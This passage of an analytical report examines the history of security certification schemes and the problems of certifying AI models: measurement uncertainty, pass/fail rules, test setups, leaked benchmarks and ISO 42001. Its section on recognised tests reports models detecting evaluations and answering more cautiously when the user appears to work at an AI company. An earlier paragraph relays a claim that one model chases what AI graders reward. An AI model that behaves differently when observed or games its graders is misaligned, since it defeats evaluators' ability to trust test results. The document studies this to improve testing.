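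The American scheme grew quickly, from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. A federal policy had required evaluated products for national security systems since July 2002. Agencies could defer compliance when no evaluated product met their needs or had current technology, so a vendor without a certificate might still make a sale. Ten of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the list were not the latest versions.

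GAO also found benefits. Officials said evaluations led to two or three fixes per product on average, and six of seven vendors said the evaluations had improved how they developed software. But NIAP had never collected data on the flaws, partly because the laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. It therefore could not show whether certified products were more secure than others, or whether one laboratory found more flaws than another. Outsiders could not tell how consistently the laboratories applied the criteria.

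### Narrow profiles in the United States

From about 2009 NIAP moved away from general assurance levels. It now accepts only products that match a protection profile it has approved for their type, and the profile prescribes the tests. For a network device, for example, the evaluator sets several time limits for inactive sessions and checks that the device ends the session at each one. Two laboratories that follow those instructions should get the same result, because they have much less to interpret than the evaluators who had to decide what a "named object" was.

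The tests show that particular functions work, but they are less suited to finding flaws that nobody anticipated when writing the profile. A router can end idle sessions on time and still let an attacker in through a programming error elsewhere. The National Research Council had warned in 1991 that testing alone could not justify confidence in a system, because computers have too many possible inputs to try them all. This was why evaluators had originally read design documents.

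In 2014 NIAP stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, the work for which the Orange Book had been written, did not improve security enough to justify the cost. The countries in the Common Criteria arrangement also reduced what they accept from one another automatically. They used to accept evaluations up to EAL4, but since 2014 they have accepted only those against jointly written profiles or at the two lowest levels. The old system promised deeper examination, but this depended on the judgement of different laboratories, which foreign buyers had to trust.

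### Lipner's and Baker's verdicts

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He reviewed the drafts and later ran Microsoft's programme for developing secure software, so he is well placed to judge, but he saw evaluation largely from the vendors' side. His strongest argument is that careful evaluation did not make products safer. Evaluators examined designs in detail and vendors spent heavily on documents, yet when independent researchers began attacking commercial products in the late 1990s, the evaluated ones did no better than the rest. The governments running the schemes eventually agreed that the detailed examinations had brought no benefit.

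If that is right, more precise wording would not have saved the Orange Book, because laboratories could have agreed on whether a product met requirements that had little to do with how attackers got in. Lipner also argues that government was too small a customer to change what the industry built, so vendors treated evaluation as a cost of selling to it. Jonathan Shapiro, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist and prominent critic of the Common Criteria, was milder, saying in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation had some benefit but was "not cost-effective".

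Lipner's main claim is stronger than his evidence for it. He cites a 2008 conference presentation, and GAO's findings show that the American scheme lacked the data to test the claim. He also leaves open whether vendors would have added C2's functions, such as audit logs, without the Center's pressure. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's blog post, argues that "C2 by '92" was one reason for the stronger security of Windows NT, on which today's Windows is based. If so, one of the lowest classes brought a large benefit, but this is little evidence that the expensive classes did.

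Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, similarly calls the whole history "at best a partial success" in *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, a 2025 study for Microsoft's series on what AI testing can learn from other fields. He writes that sixty years after time-sharing began to worry defence agencies, setting standards and testing against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but not a very good one. He attributes the failures partly to politics and policy, and expects them to be informative about AI safety standards. The history supports his view of the causes. The Center turned away foreign vendors, which encouraged a rival set of criteria, and a procurement officer blocked the demand that the ladder was supposed to create.

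### Smart cards and the EU scheme

The best counterexample to both men's arguments is the smart card, the kind of chip found in bank cards and passports. Schneier doubted that the Common Criteria would work "except in a few isolated areas", but he used the smart card to show what a good profile could contain: resistance to cloning, secure protocols and protection against physical reverse engineering. A card is small and has few functions, and its buyers largely agree on what an attacker wants, usually the secret key inside.

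European laboratories test these chips by attacking them. They measure a chip's power consumption for clues to the key, disturb its calculations with lasers, and open it up to probe the circuits. When an attack works, they score its difficulty, with points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to samples it required. For the highest rating, every successful attack must score at least 31 points. Laboratories, chip makers and certification bodies jointly update the list of attacks and the scoring rules. Testers still work as tiger teams, but the shared scale makes different teams' results comparable.

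We cannot know exactly how much the certificates improved the cards, because banks and passport authorities also had strong reasons to demand better chips. Some certified chips have had serious flaws. Still, evaluators kept up with real attackers for longer in this product class than in any other, and the in-depth evaluation that NIAP gave up for operating systems seems to have been worthwhile here.

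The European Union has kept that depth in its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how capable an attacker the laboratory must consider when it looks for weaknesses. Certificates normally last up to five years. At the "high" level, a national authority must issue the certificate itself or authorise another body to do so. Evaluators still have to use judgement, so the scheme's consistency will depend on shared methods like the one for smart cards.

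An AI model is more like an operating system than a smart card, because it has many uses, changes often and faces attackers with many aims. The scoring method could still be useful for adversarial testing. If testers recorded the time, skill and equipment each successful attack took, a buyer could learn more from two laboratories' reports than if the reports gave only the number of successful attacks.

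Undefined terms are already a problem in American AI policy. EO 14409, an executive order on classified testing of AI models, gives some organisations the title of "trusted partner". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that the title has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess who qualifies. It also proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The Computer Security Center did much the same when it drew evaluators from MITRE, which runs such centres. Vendors complained that the young graduates judging their products had less experience than the engineers who built them.

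## Measuring an AI system well enough to pass or fail it

A laboratory can follow a test method exactly and still get a different result the next day, because an AI model may answer the same question differently each time. Metrologists call the closeness of agreement between results *repeatability* when one laboratory retests the same system under the same conditions, and *reproducibility* when different laboratories test it with their own staff and equipment. A test has *validity* if it measures the property that the certificate claims. The *decision rule* specifies how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it passes or fails a system.

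*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of repeatability. Eight models answered the same opinion questions ten times and contradicted themselves 13% of the time on average, from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Averages were much steadier, and when the researchers paraphrased all 18 items of one questionnaire, the new average scores had a 0.99 correlation with the old ones. A laboratory can therefore measure an average well even if single answers are erratic. This helps less with a safety requirement, where the verdict may depend on two or three rare failures.

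Validity is harder to quantify. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the "alignment" part of the GDPx benchmark, against a previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, relays these results but still finds the model "pretty misaligned" and thinks it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. One reviewer's impression doesn't refute a benchmark, but asking permission and protecting personal data are a small part of what most people mean by alignment. A certificate based on this score should therefore name those two behaviors rather than "alignment".

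### A worked example: at most 1% harmful responses

Suppose a standard allows a system to give harmful responses to at most 1% of a certain kind of prompt, and requires the laboratory to show this with 95% confidence. The decision rule that needs the fewest test prompts is to permit no failures.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a harmless response is 0.99 on one attempt, and the chance that all n independent attempts are harmless is 0.99^n. The laboratory wants a system this bad to pass at most 5% of the time, so it needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so the laboratory needs at least 299 attempts.

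A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the standard allows, passes with probability 0.995^299, or about 22%. If two laboratories test it, the chance that one passes it and the other fails it is 2 × 0.223 × 0.777, or about 35%, even if neither makes a mistake. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system can fail only about once in 5,800 attempts.

Other rules give different results:

| Attempts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at 0.5% | Two laboratories disagree at 0.5% |
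|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 5% | 77% | 36% |
| 3,140 | 22 | 5% | 95% | 9% |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 81% | 31% |

The first four rows all meet the 95% requirement. With 1,000 attempts and no failures allowed, the laboratories agree, but only because they fail nearly every system. With 1,693 attempts and ten failures allowed, the better system usually passes, but the laboratories disagree about as often as in the original test. Disagreement is most common when the chance of passing is near 50%, and the system's 77% chance is about as far from 50% as its original 22% chance. It takes roughly 3,140 attempts, more than ten times the original number, to give the better system a fair chance of passing and get two laboratories to agree on the result.

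The last row shows the rule most people would probably apply if the standard didn't mention uncertainty, which is to pass the system if its measured failure rate is no more than 1%. Two failures in 299 attempts is 0.67%, so the system passes. Under this rule, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes 42% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% passes 6% of the time. The developer bears most of the uncertainty under the first rule, while the public bears most of it under the last.

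No rule prevents all disagreement between laboratories. Even with 3,140 attempts, a system with a true rate of 0.7% passes a little over half the time, so two laboratories would disagree about it almost half the time. More attempts narrow the range of systems for which this happens. A scheme could add a third verdict, "inconclusive", followed by more testing, but it would have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because a laboratory that keeps testing until the result looks good will pass more than the stated 5% of bad systems.

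The same problem arises if developers can try several laboratories until one passes their system. A system with a true failure rate of 1% that goes to five laboratories under the zero-failure rule has a 22% chance of getting at least one pass. The scheme therefore needs a record of every test a developer commissions, including abandoned tests.

Even a correct pass has a narrow meaning. The 95% is how often systems at the limit fail the test. It is not the probability that a certified system complies, which also depends on how many noncompliant systems apply. The 1% is a rate per attempt, so someone who asks a system with that rate 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response, if the results are independent.

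### Why attempts are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that each attempt uses a prompt drawn independently from those the standard covers. Suppose the laboratory instead writes 30 prompts and runs each one ten times. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the 300 attempts provide no more information than 30 would, and zero failures show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

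Most models fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ is how strongly the repeats resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 attempts then count as about 55 independent ones, enough to support a limit of roughly 5%. Different prompts can also resemble one another, for instance if one person wrote them all or they all use the same trick to get round the model's training. A laboratory that wants to show a low rate should generally spend its budget on more prompts before more repeats.

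Attackers are a worse problem because they look for prompts that work and reuse them, rather than choosing prompts at random. A rate measured on ordinary customers' questions might predict how often ordinary customers will see harmful responses, but it is of little use for predicting how often someone who is trying to get one will succeed. Smart-card laboratories avoid this problem by scoring how hard an attack is to carry out instead of how often attacks succeed.

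At this scale, another AI model usually judges each response. If the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless responses, a system that never gives a harmful response would fail the 299-attempt test 45% of the time (1 − 0.998^299). People can check every flagged response, which takes little work because there are few of them, but this does not catch the harmful responses that the judge misses. If it misses one in five, a system with a true rate of 1.25% appears to be exactly at the 1% limit. To estimate the misses, people have to read a sample of the responses that the judge passed, and the sample has to be large if failures are rare.

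### How much the test setup matters

The test setup is the set of prompts, tools, software and computing budget with which a laboratory runs the system. Small changes to it can have large effects on the results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small open models on the same 2,365 school science questions in 32 configurations, which differed in the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2-0.5B both averaged about 61%, but accuracy varied across the configurations by 26 percentage points for the first and eight for the second. Most of the variation came from the number of examples in the first model and from the wording in the second, so a laboratory could not correct for the setup with one fixed allowance. Two slightly larger models varied by only two and four points. The strongest models may vary even less on questions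 this easy, but tests of AI agents involve many more settings.

ARC-AGI-3, a good example of such a test, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's researchers examined the attempts and found two causes of the low score in the official software that connected the model to the games. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%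 and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

This is called under-elicitation, which means that a test fails to bring out an ability that the system has. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, replied that its standard setup leaves out each provider's own features in order to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two setups answer different questions. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the "provider adapter" shows how well a model does with the features that its developer designed for it. These are the scores for GPT-6 Astra, by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

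| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, the effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points, and using a little reasoning gives a worse score than using none. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score.

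The gap between adapter and standard scores remained in the next generation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. If a certificate required 75%, only Fable of the three would pass on the standard setup, but the other two would pass with their adapters.

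The right test setup depends on what is being certified. If the certificate is about how reliably a product works, the laboratory should test it as customers will run it. If the certificate is about a model being unable to do something dangerous, the laboratory should use the best setup that a capable attacker could assemble, because a weak setup can produce a false pass. OpenAI looked for the missing settings because it wanted a higher score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would be happy with a low score and would have no commercial reason to find out what the test had missed.

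The laboratory also has to decide in advance which result counts. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI gave journalists a draft with an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% for GPT-6 Astra, then published a score of 99.99%. Those figures are close to ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may have just switched to the better run. On the same page, a competitor's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that such adjustments between draft and final version are normal. They may well be, but a company near a pass mark could use them to get its certificate.

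Checking repeatability on such a test is expensive. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9%. Ten repeats would cost nearly $190,000, which is more than a whole EAL2 security evaluation cost in the mid-2000s.

### Right once or right every time

Most published scores measure how often a model is right on a single try, which can differ from how often it is right on every repeated try. Suppose a model scores 97% on a single try, and a laboratory asks each question five times and counts only the questions the model gets right every time. If the model always misses the same 3% of questions, it still scores 97%. If it has an independent 97% chance of being right on every try, its score falls to about 86% (0.97^5).

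A more lenient rule counts a question as solved if any of the five tries succeeds. Under this rule, the same model with independent errors scores nearly 100%.

A buyer who wants to run a system unattended mostly needs to know how often it succeeds on every repeated attempt at a task, while someone worried about a dangerous ability needs to know whether the system ever succeeds. A certificate would have to state which of these the laboratory measured.

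### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A model may have seen the test questions, or discussions of them, during training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of this using SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public software projects. Normally, a model gets the project's code and has to fix the bug. The researchers instead gave models only the text of the report and asked which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76% on projects in SWE-bench but no more than 53% on other projects. More predictable file names in the SWE-bench projects could explain some of that gap, but memory of the benchmark is the more likely explanation for much of it.

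Leaks can spoil a safety test in the same way. A developer that knows the harmful prompts can train its model to refuse those and little else. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). But outsiders can't check the quality of secret questions, and a laboratory that tests a model on the developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer. The laboratory would need a contract that forbids the developer to keep them, or a new set for each test.

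Models can also recognise a test even when the questions are new. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed.

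Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In a related experiment reported in August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models reasoned longer and more critically, and answered more cautiously, when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

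Even a small effect could matter under a strict limit. If a model gives harmful responses 0.2% of the time when it suspects a test and 1.2% of the time otherwise, it will usually pass the 3,140-attempt test if it suspects it is being tested, even though it doesn't meet the standard the rest of the time.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. A certification scheme could use designed tests to look for dangers that have not occurred yet, and samples of real use to check whether the rates measured in the laboratory hold outside it. The assessor would need access to those samples, and users' privacy would have to be protected.

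### The methods now being written

The most practical guidance for outside testers comes from a network of government AI institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. Among other things, it tells evaluators to:

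- define what they want to measure before they choose a test
- run several trials of each question and report the uncertainty
- check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample
- record the model version, the company serving the model, and all settings
- keep full logs and read some of them, especially those of failed or odd runs

It also explains how evaluators can look for a better setup without misleading themselves. They should set aside a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final result, which nobody should look at until tuning is over. The network calls failure to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A laboratory that needs 299 fresh prompts for its final result would therefore need about 1,000 to 1,500 in total, although the network notes that the percentages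 are only a rule of thumb and that a very large set needs less tuning data.

Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with independent testing. Providers may serve weaker versions of a model, for instance by using less precise arithmetic to save money. The network therefore tells evaluators to check early that their results broadly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty setup, but if a laboratory looks for errors only when its scores differ from the developer's, its final scores will tend to match them.

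The guidance would not be enough to run the worked example above. It leaves out adversarial testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and most of what is specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no decision rule.

The network built on AI 800-2, a NIST draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The network was still citing the initial draft in July.

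A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system, and that treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. This lets an evaluator estimate how a system would do on similar questions outside the benchmark, which is closer to what a certificate is meant to establish than a score on one fixed list. NIST tried the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also shows how much of the variation comes from each source, so a laboratory can decide whether to add questions or repeat the existing ones more often.

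ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, an overview of how to test AI systems, came out in 2025 as a technical specification, which they use when a subject is still developing or there isn't yet enough agreement for a full international standard. Other parts, including one on red-teaming, were in preparation then. An overview helps a laboratory plan its work, but it doesn't specify tests closely enough for two laboratories to run them the same way.

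The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. But Krywko's September 2026 article reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Testing the same system in several laboratories

Other fields measure reproducibility with an interlaboratory trial. The organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each one tests them repeatedly without seeing the others' results. A statistician then separates the variance within laboratories from the variance between them. The total variance is the sum of the two.

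Running more attempts reduces the random scatter in each laboratory's results, but not the differences caused by their prompts. Suppose that laboratory A's prompts draw harmful responses from a system 0.3% of the time, and laboratory B's do so 0.8% of the time. With 299 attempts and no failures allowed, the two laboratories reach different verdicts about 42% of the time. With 3,140 attempts and 22 failures allowed, A practically always passes the system and B fails it more than two times out of three, so they disagree about 70% of the time. Disagreement rises because the larger test measures each laboratory's failure rate more precisely, and those rates fall on opposite sides of the pass threshold. A scheme that pays for thousands of attempts before it has agreed on the setup will get precise results that conflict.

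In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes announced a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The test was a pilot for larger exercises, and the institutes ran it mainly to learn how to test jointly. It did not go as far as having each institute issue a separate verdict on the same requirement and counting how often the verdicts matched.

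The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows more about why test results disagree, although nobody planned it as a trial. Two organisations tested the same model on the same public games, and one got almost three times the other's score. They could trace the difference to two settings because ARC Prize had published its software and game logs. If both had reported only a score, outsiders could not have told whether the model, the setup or chance caused the difference.

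A proper trial would be feasible now. The organiser could give five or six laboratories the same frozen model version and the same written requirement, and have them register their setups before they start. It could also include a system whose failure rate it already knows, such as a harmless model with added software that inserts a marked "harmful" response at random in 0.5% of replies. If a laboratory reported 2% for this system, the organiser would know that its grading or counting was wrong, without having to decide which laboratory was right about the real model.

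## Choosing who owns the standard and what it certifies

A standard needs an owner to publish the requirements that laboratories test against and to settle disputes about them. The owner also decides whether to certify a product or the organisation behind it. The governments that wrote the Orange Book and the Common Criteria chose to certify products, while a group of British companies chose organisations. The companies' advice on information security became the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 about 13 years after they started.

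### From company manual to ISO/IEC 27001

According to High Table's *The History of ISO 27001*, a British government office called the Commercial Computer Security Centre had to write criteria for evaluating the security of IT products and a code of good practice for information security in the early 1990s. The product criteria fed into the European ITSEC criteria, and the code led to ISO/IEC 27001.

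The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) formed a working party with private companies in 1992, according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names seven of them: BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide Building Society, Shell and Unilever. Practitioners usually trace much of the text to an in-house security manual that Shell contributed, although BSI lists Shell only as one of the seven. Most of these companies bought computers rather than selling them, so they had little reason to write rules that suited vendors.

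BSI published the group's code of practice in 1993 as PD 0003. A revised version, BSI's *Information security management* (1995), became British Standard BS 7799 in February 1995. The code was still only advice. A company could pay an outsider to compare its practices with the code, but UKAS had no scheme for accrediting that outsider. An interim scheme called c:cure started in April 1997.

In February 1998, BSI published a second part of the standard, which companies could be assessed against. The DTI commissioned a certification scheme the same year, and BSI managed it. *Toward Standardization of Information Security* (Stacey, 2000) lists six certifiers that UKAS had accredited by September 2000, including BSI's certification business. BSI therefore sold the standard, ran the scheme and competed for certification clients, much as UL wrote standards for the products it tested.

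### What changed between "should" and "shall"

Standards writers use "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement. The 1995 code said that managers should approve a written security policy and tell their staff about it. Part 2 uses "shall" for both actions, so an auditor can record a failure if employees have never heard of the policy.

The drafters could not simply change the verb throughout, because some of the code's more than 100 controls made no sense for some companies. A firm that writes no software, for example, doesn't need rules for programmers. Part 2 instead required each company to assess its own risks, select controls, and justify the selection in a document called a statement of applicability. The compulsory part is mostly this method of choosing controls, so two companies with the same certificate can have quite different protections. A customer who wants to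 know whether one of them encrypts its backups has to ask for the statement, which is often confidential.

BSI took the recommendations to ISO and IEC first, and they were fast-tracked and published in December 2000 as ISO/IEC 17799. Stacey mistakenly expected certifiers to start offering certificates for it. Because the text contained only recommendations, auditors had no requirements against which to fail an organization. The certifiable part became ISO/IEC 27001 only in 2005. In *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (2024), Humphries, who led the international work, thanks BSI and the British government for their support.

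Many people who said they needed BS 7799 certification did not report having the practice it was meant to certify. Stacey reports a survey by the consultancy Gamma Secure Systems in which 581 of 673 respondents said they needed the certification, but only 270 of those 581 said they had an information security management system. People who answer a security consultancy's survey are not typical, but the gap suggests that many wanted the certificate mainly to show it to others.

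### How an accountants' audit became a security badge

American accountants came to assess companies' security without intending to. In 1992 their professional institute, the AICPA, issued an auditing standard called SAS 70 to solve a narrow problem. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's financial auditor needs to know that the payroll figures are reliable, but auditors cannot visit every such firm for every client. SAS 70 let one auditor examine the payroll firm and write a report that all its customers' auditors could use.

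The payroll firm's managers chose which controls to include, and the rules forbade the auditor from doing so. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011) points out that managers could leave out a critical control without realising it. This was a smaller problem while the readers were other auditors, who could be expected to notice what was missing. But data centres and hosting companies then discovered that a SAS 70 report reassured customers worried about security, and many companies posted theirs online as a seal of approval.

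The reports had little in common. A practitioner writing in Data Center Knowledge described reports with anywhere from 11 to 49 control objectives. Some operators had failed several of their own criteria and advertised the audit anyway. eWeek's *SAS70* joked that a company could pass after calling its own security lousy, provided the auditor agreed.

The AICPA did not encourage this. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* (2006) quotes one of its technical managers, Judith Sherinsky, saying of SAS 70: "It isn't a measure of security, it's a measure of financial controls". The institute nevertheless took until 2010 and 2011 to replace it with three kinds of report:

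- SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, the original purpose of SAS 70.
- SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, for readers who can interpret a detailed report.
- SOC 3 covers the same subjects in a shorter form that a company may publish.

The auditing under SAS 70 had been less of a problem than the lack of criteria. Gartner, a research firm that attacked the misuse of SAS 70, still thought that the fuller type of report gave very good assurance about the controls it covered, because the auditor evaluated them over a period of time (InsuranceNewsNet's *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security* (2010)). But customers had assumed that these were also the right controls. The AICPA supplied the missing criteria with SOC 2, though companies still design their own controls to meet them and can leave out every subject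 except security.

### Certifying a process or a product

A product certificate can show that a particular version, in a particular configuration, behaved as required in a laboratory. A process certificate can show that an organisation has put people in charge of risks, looks for problems and acts on what it finds. It also gives some evidence about products the organisation has not built yet. But it is little help against a danger that nobody in the organisation knows how to look for.

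Process standards have spread much further. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, covering 179,877 sites, and 1,474,118 for the quality-management standard ISO 9001. The American Common Criteria scheme had 127 evaluated products in 2006. The difference is very large, even though the survey numbers are rough. The ISO 9001 total was 837,978 the year before, and the increase of about 636,000 is more likely to come from a change in who reported than from new certificates.

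One reason is that a company needs only one process certificate for many products and can keep it while those products change. A product certificate is tied to a fixed configuration. *sec-certs* (2023), a large analysis of security certificates, lists this as a drawback, along with the burden on vendors with few resources. Process standards also suit almost any organisation. A bank and a bakery can both use ISO/IEC 27001, whereas a product scheme needs new tests for each type of product. ISO's management-system standards share a common structure, so a company that already has ISO 9001 can reuse much of its paperwork. Process standards are also easier to pass, because the company selects the controls and can usually fix problems the auditor finds before the certifier decides.

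Customers and governments also push organisations to get certified. Large companies ask suppliers for the certificate because that is simpler than inspecting each one. *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation?* (Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind, 2026) studied the spread of ISO/IEC 27001 in 128 countries from 2006 to 2017 and concluded that organisations may use it as a signal to outsiders, especially where regulation is less strict. The certificate can become popular for all these reasons even if it doesn't make anybody more secure.

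### Does ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduce incidents?

Nobody seems to have shown that certifying an organisation's information security management reduces security incidents. The most favourable figure comes from BSI's brochure *How an information security management system can help your business*, in which 51.6% of certified organisations reported fewer incidents. However, BSI sells the certificates, the organisations had paid for them, and the brochure doesn't compare them with an uncertified group. A larger share of the organisations, 62%, reported a better competitive position.

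Share prices don't settle the matter either. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications and 145 under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme based on a few basic technical protections. Prices fell after ISO/IEC 27001 certification and rose after Cyber Essentials certification. However, other researchers have found gains after ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and investors may be reacting to cost or expected sales rather than security.

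South Korea has better records than most countries because its government runs a similar scheme, ISMS-P, for security and personal data. The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches. One was the online retailer Coupang, whose breach affected 33.7 million customers and whose certificate covered all its services. These figures don't show whether certification helps, because there is no matching figure for uncertified companies, and companies that hold a lot of personal data are both more likely to seek certification and more attractive to attackers.

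A good comparison would need far more companies. Suppose certification cut the share of companies with a breach from 10% to 8%, a worthwhile reduction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 certified companies and 3,200 similar uncertified ones. The whole Korean scheme is less than a tenth the size of either group.

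Security controls themselves seem to work. In survey data from Israeli firms, those that adopted more controls were less likely to be breached, even after researchers accounted for firms often investing in security after an attack. So the doubt is about how much a certificate adds to the controls a company would have had anyway.

The Korean government evidently thinks its audits relied too much on documents. In April 2026 it announced that assessors would also watch live demonstrations, look for vulnerabilities and try to break in, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. This adds some product-testing methods to a process scheme, and an AI scheme could include them from the start.

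### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management-system standard for AI, in December 2023, with the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001. If a company runs a customer-service chatbot, the auditor reads its AI policy, finds out who is responsible for the chatbot, and checks that the company has assessed the risks and the effects on people. The auditor then asks for evidence that the planned measures are in place: records about data, checks on the company that supplies the model, logs of complaints, and minutes of the meetings where managers reviewed them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that certificates are usually valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

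Suppose the company's own rules limit harmful responses to 1%. An auditor can ask for the test results and find out what staff did when the rate reached 2%. But the company chose the limit, the prompts and the method of judging responses. A competitor with a limit of 5% and equally complete records could get the same certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a customer almost no direct information about how a model behaves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". Good records may make bad behaviour less likely, or at least easier to trace, but there is no evidence on this yet for AI.

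CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of ISO 42001 certificates, and calls the certificate AI's "first global trust mark". It also warns that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers or prevent misuse. The scope can also be narrow. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covered four named services. A buyer who sees only the company's name and "ISO 42001" could make the same mistake as the customers who trusted SAS 70.

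The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is unclear. The ISO Survey for 2024 covers 16 management-system standards, but not this one. BSI issued its first certificate to KPMG Australia in November 2024, and Boston Consulting Group said in January 2026 that it had been among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide. The total is probably in the hundreds by now, but this is a guess. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

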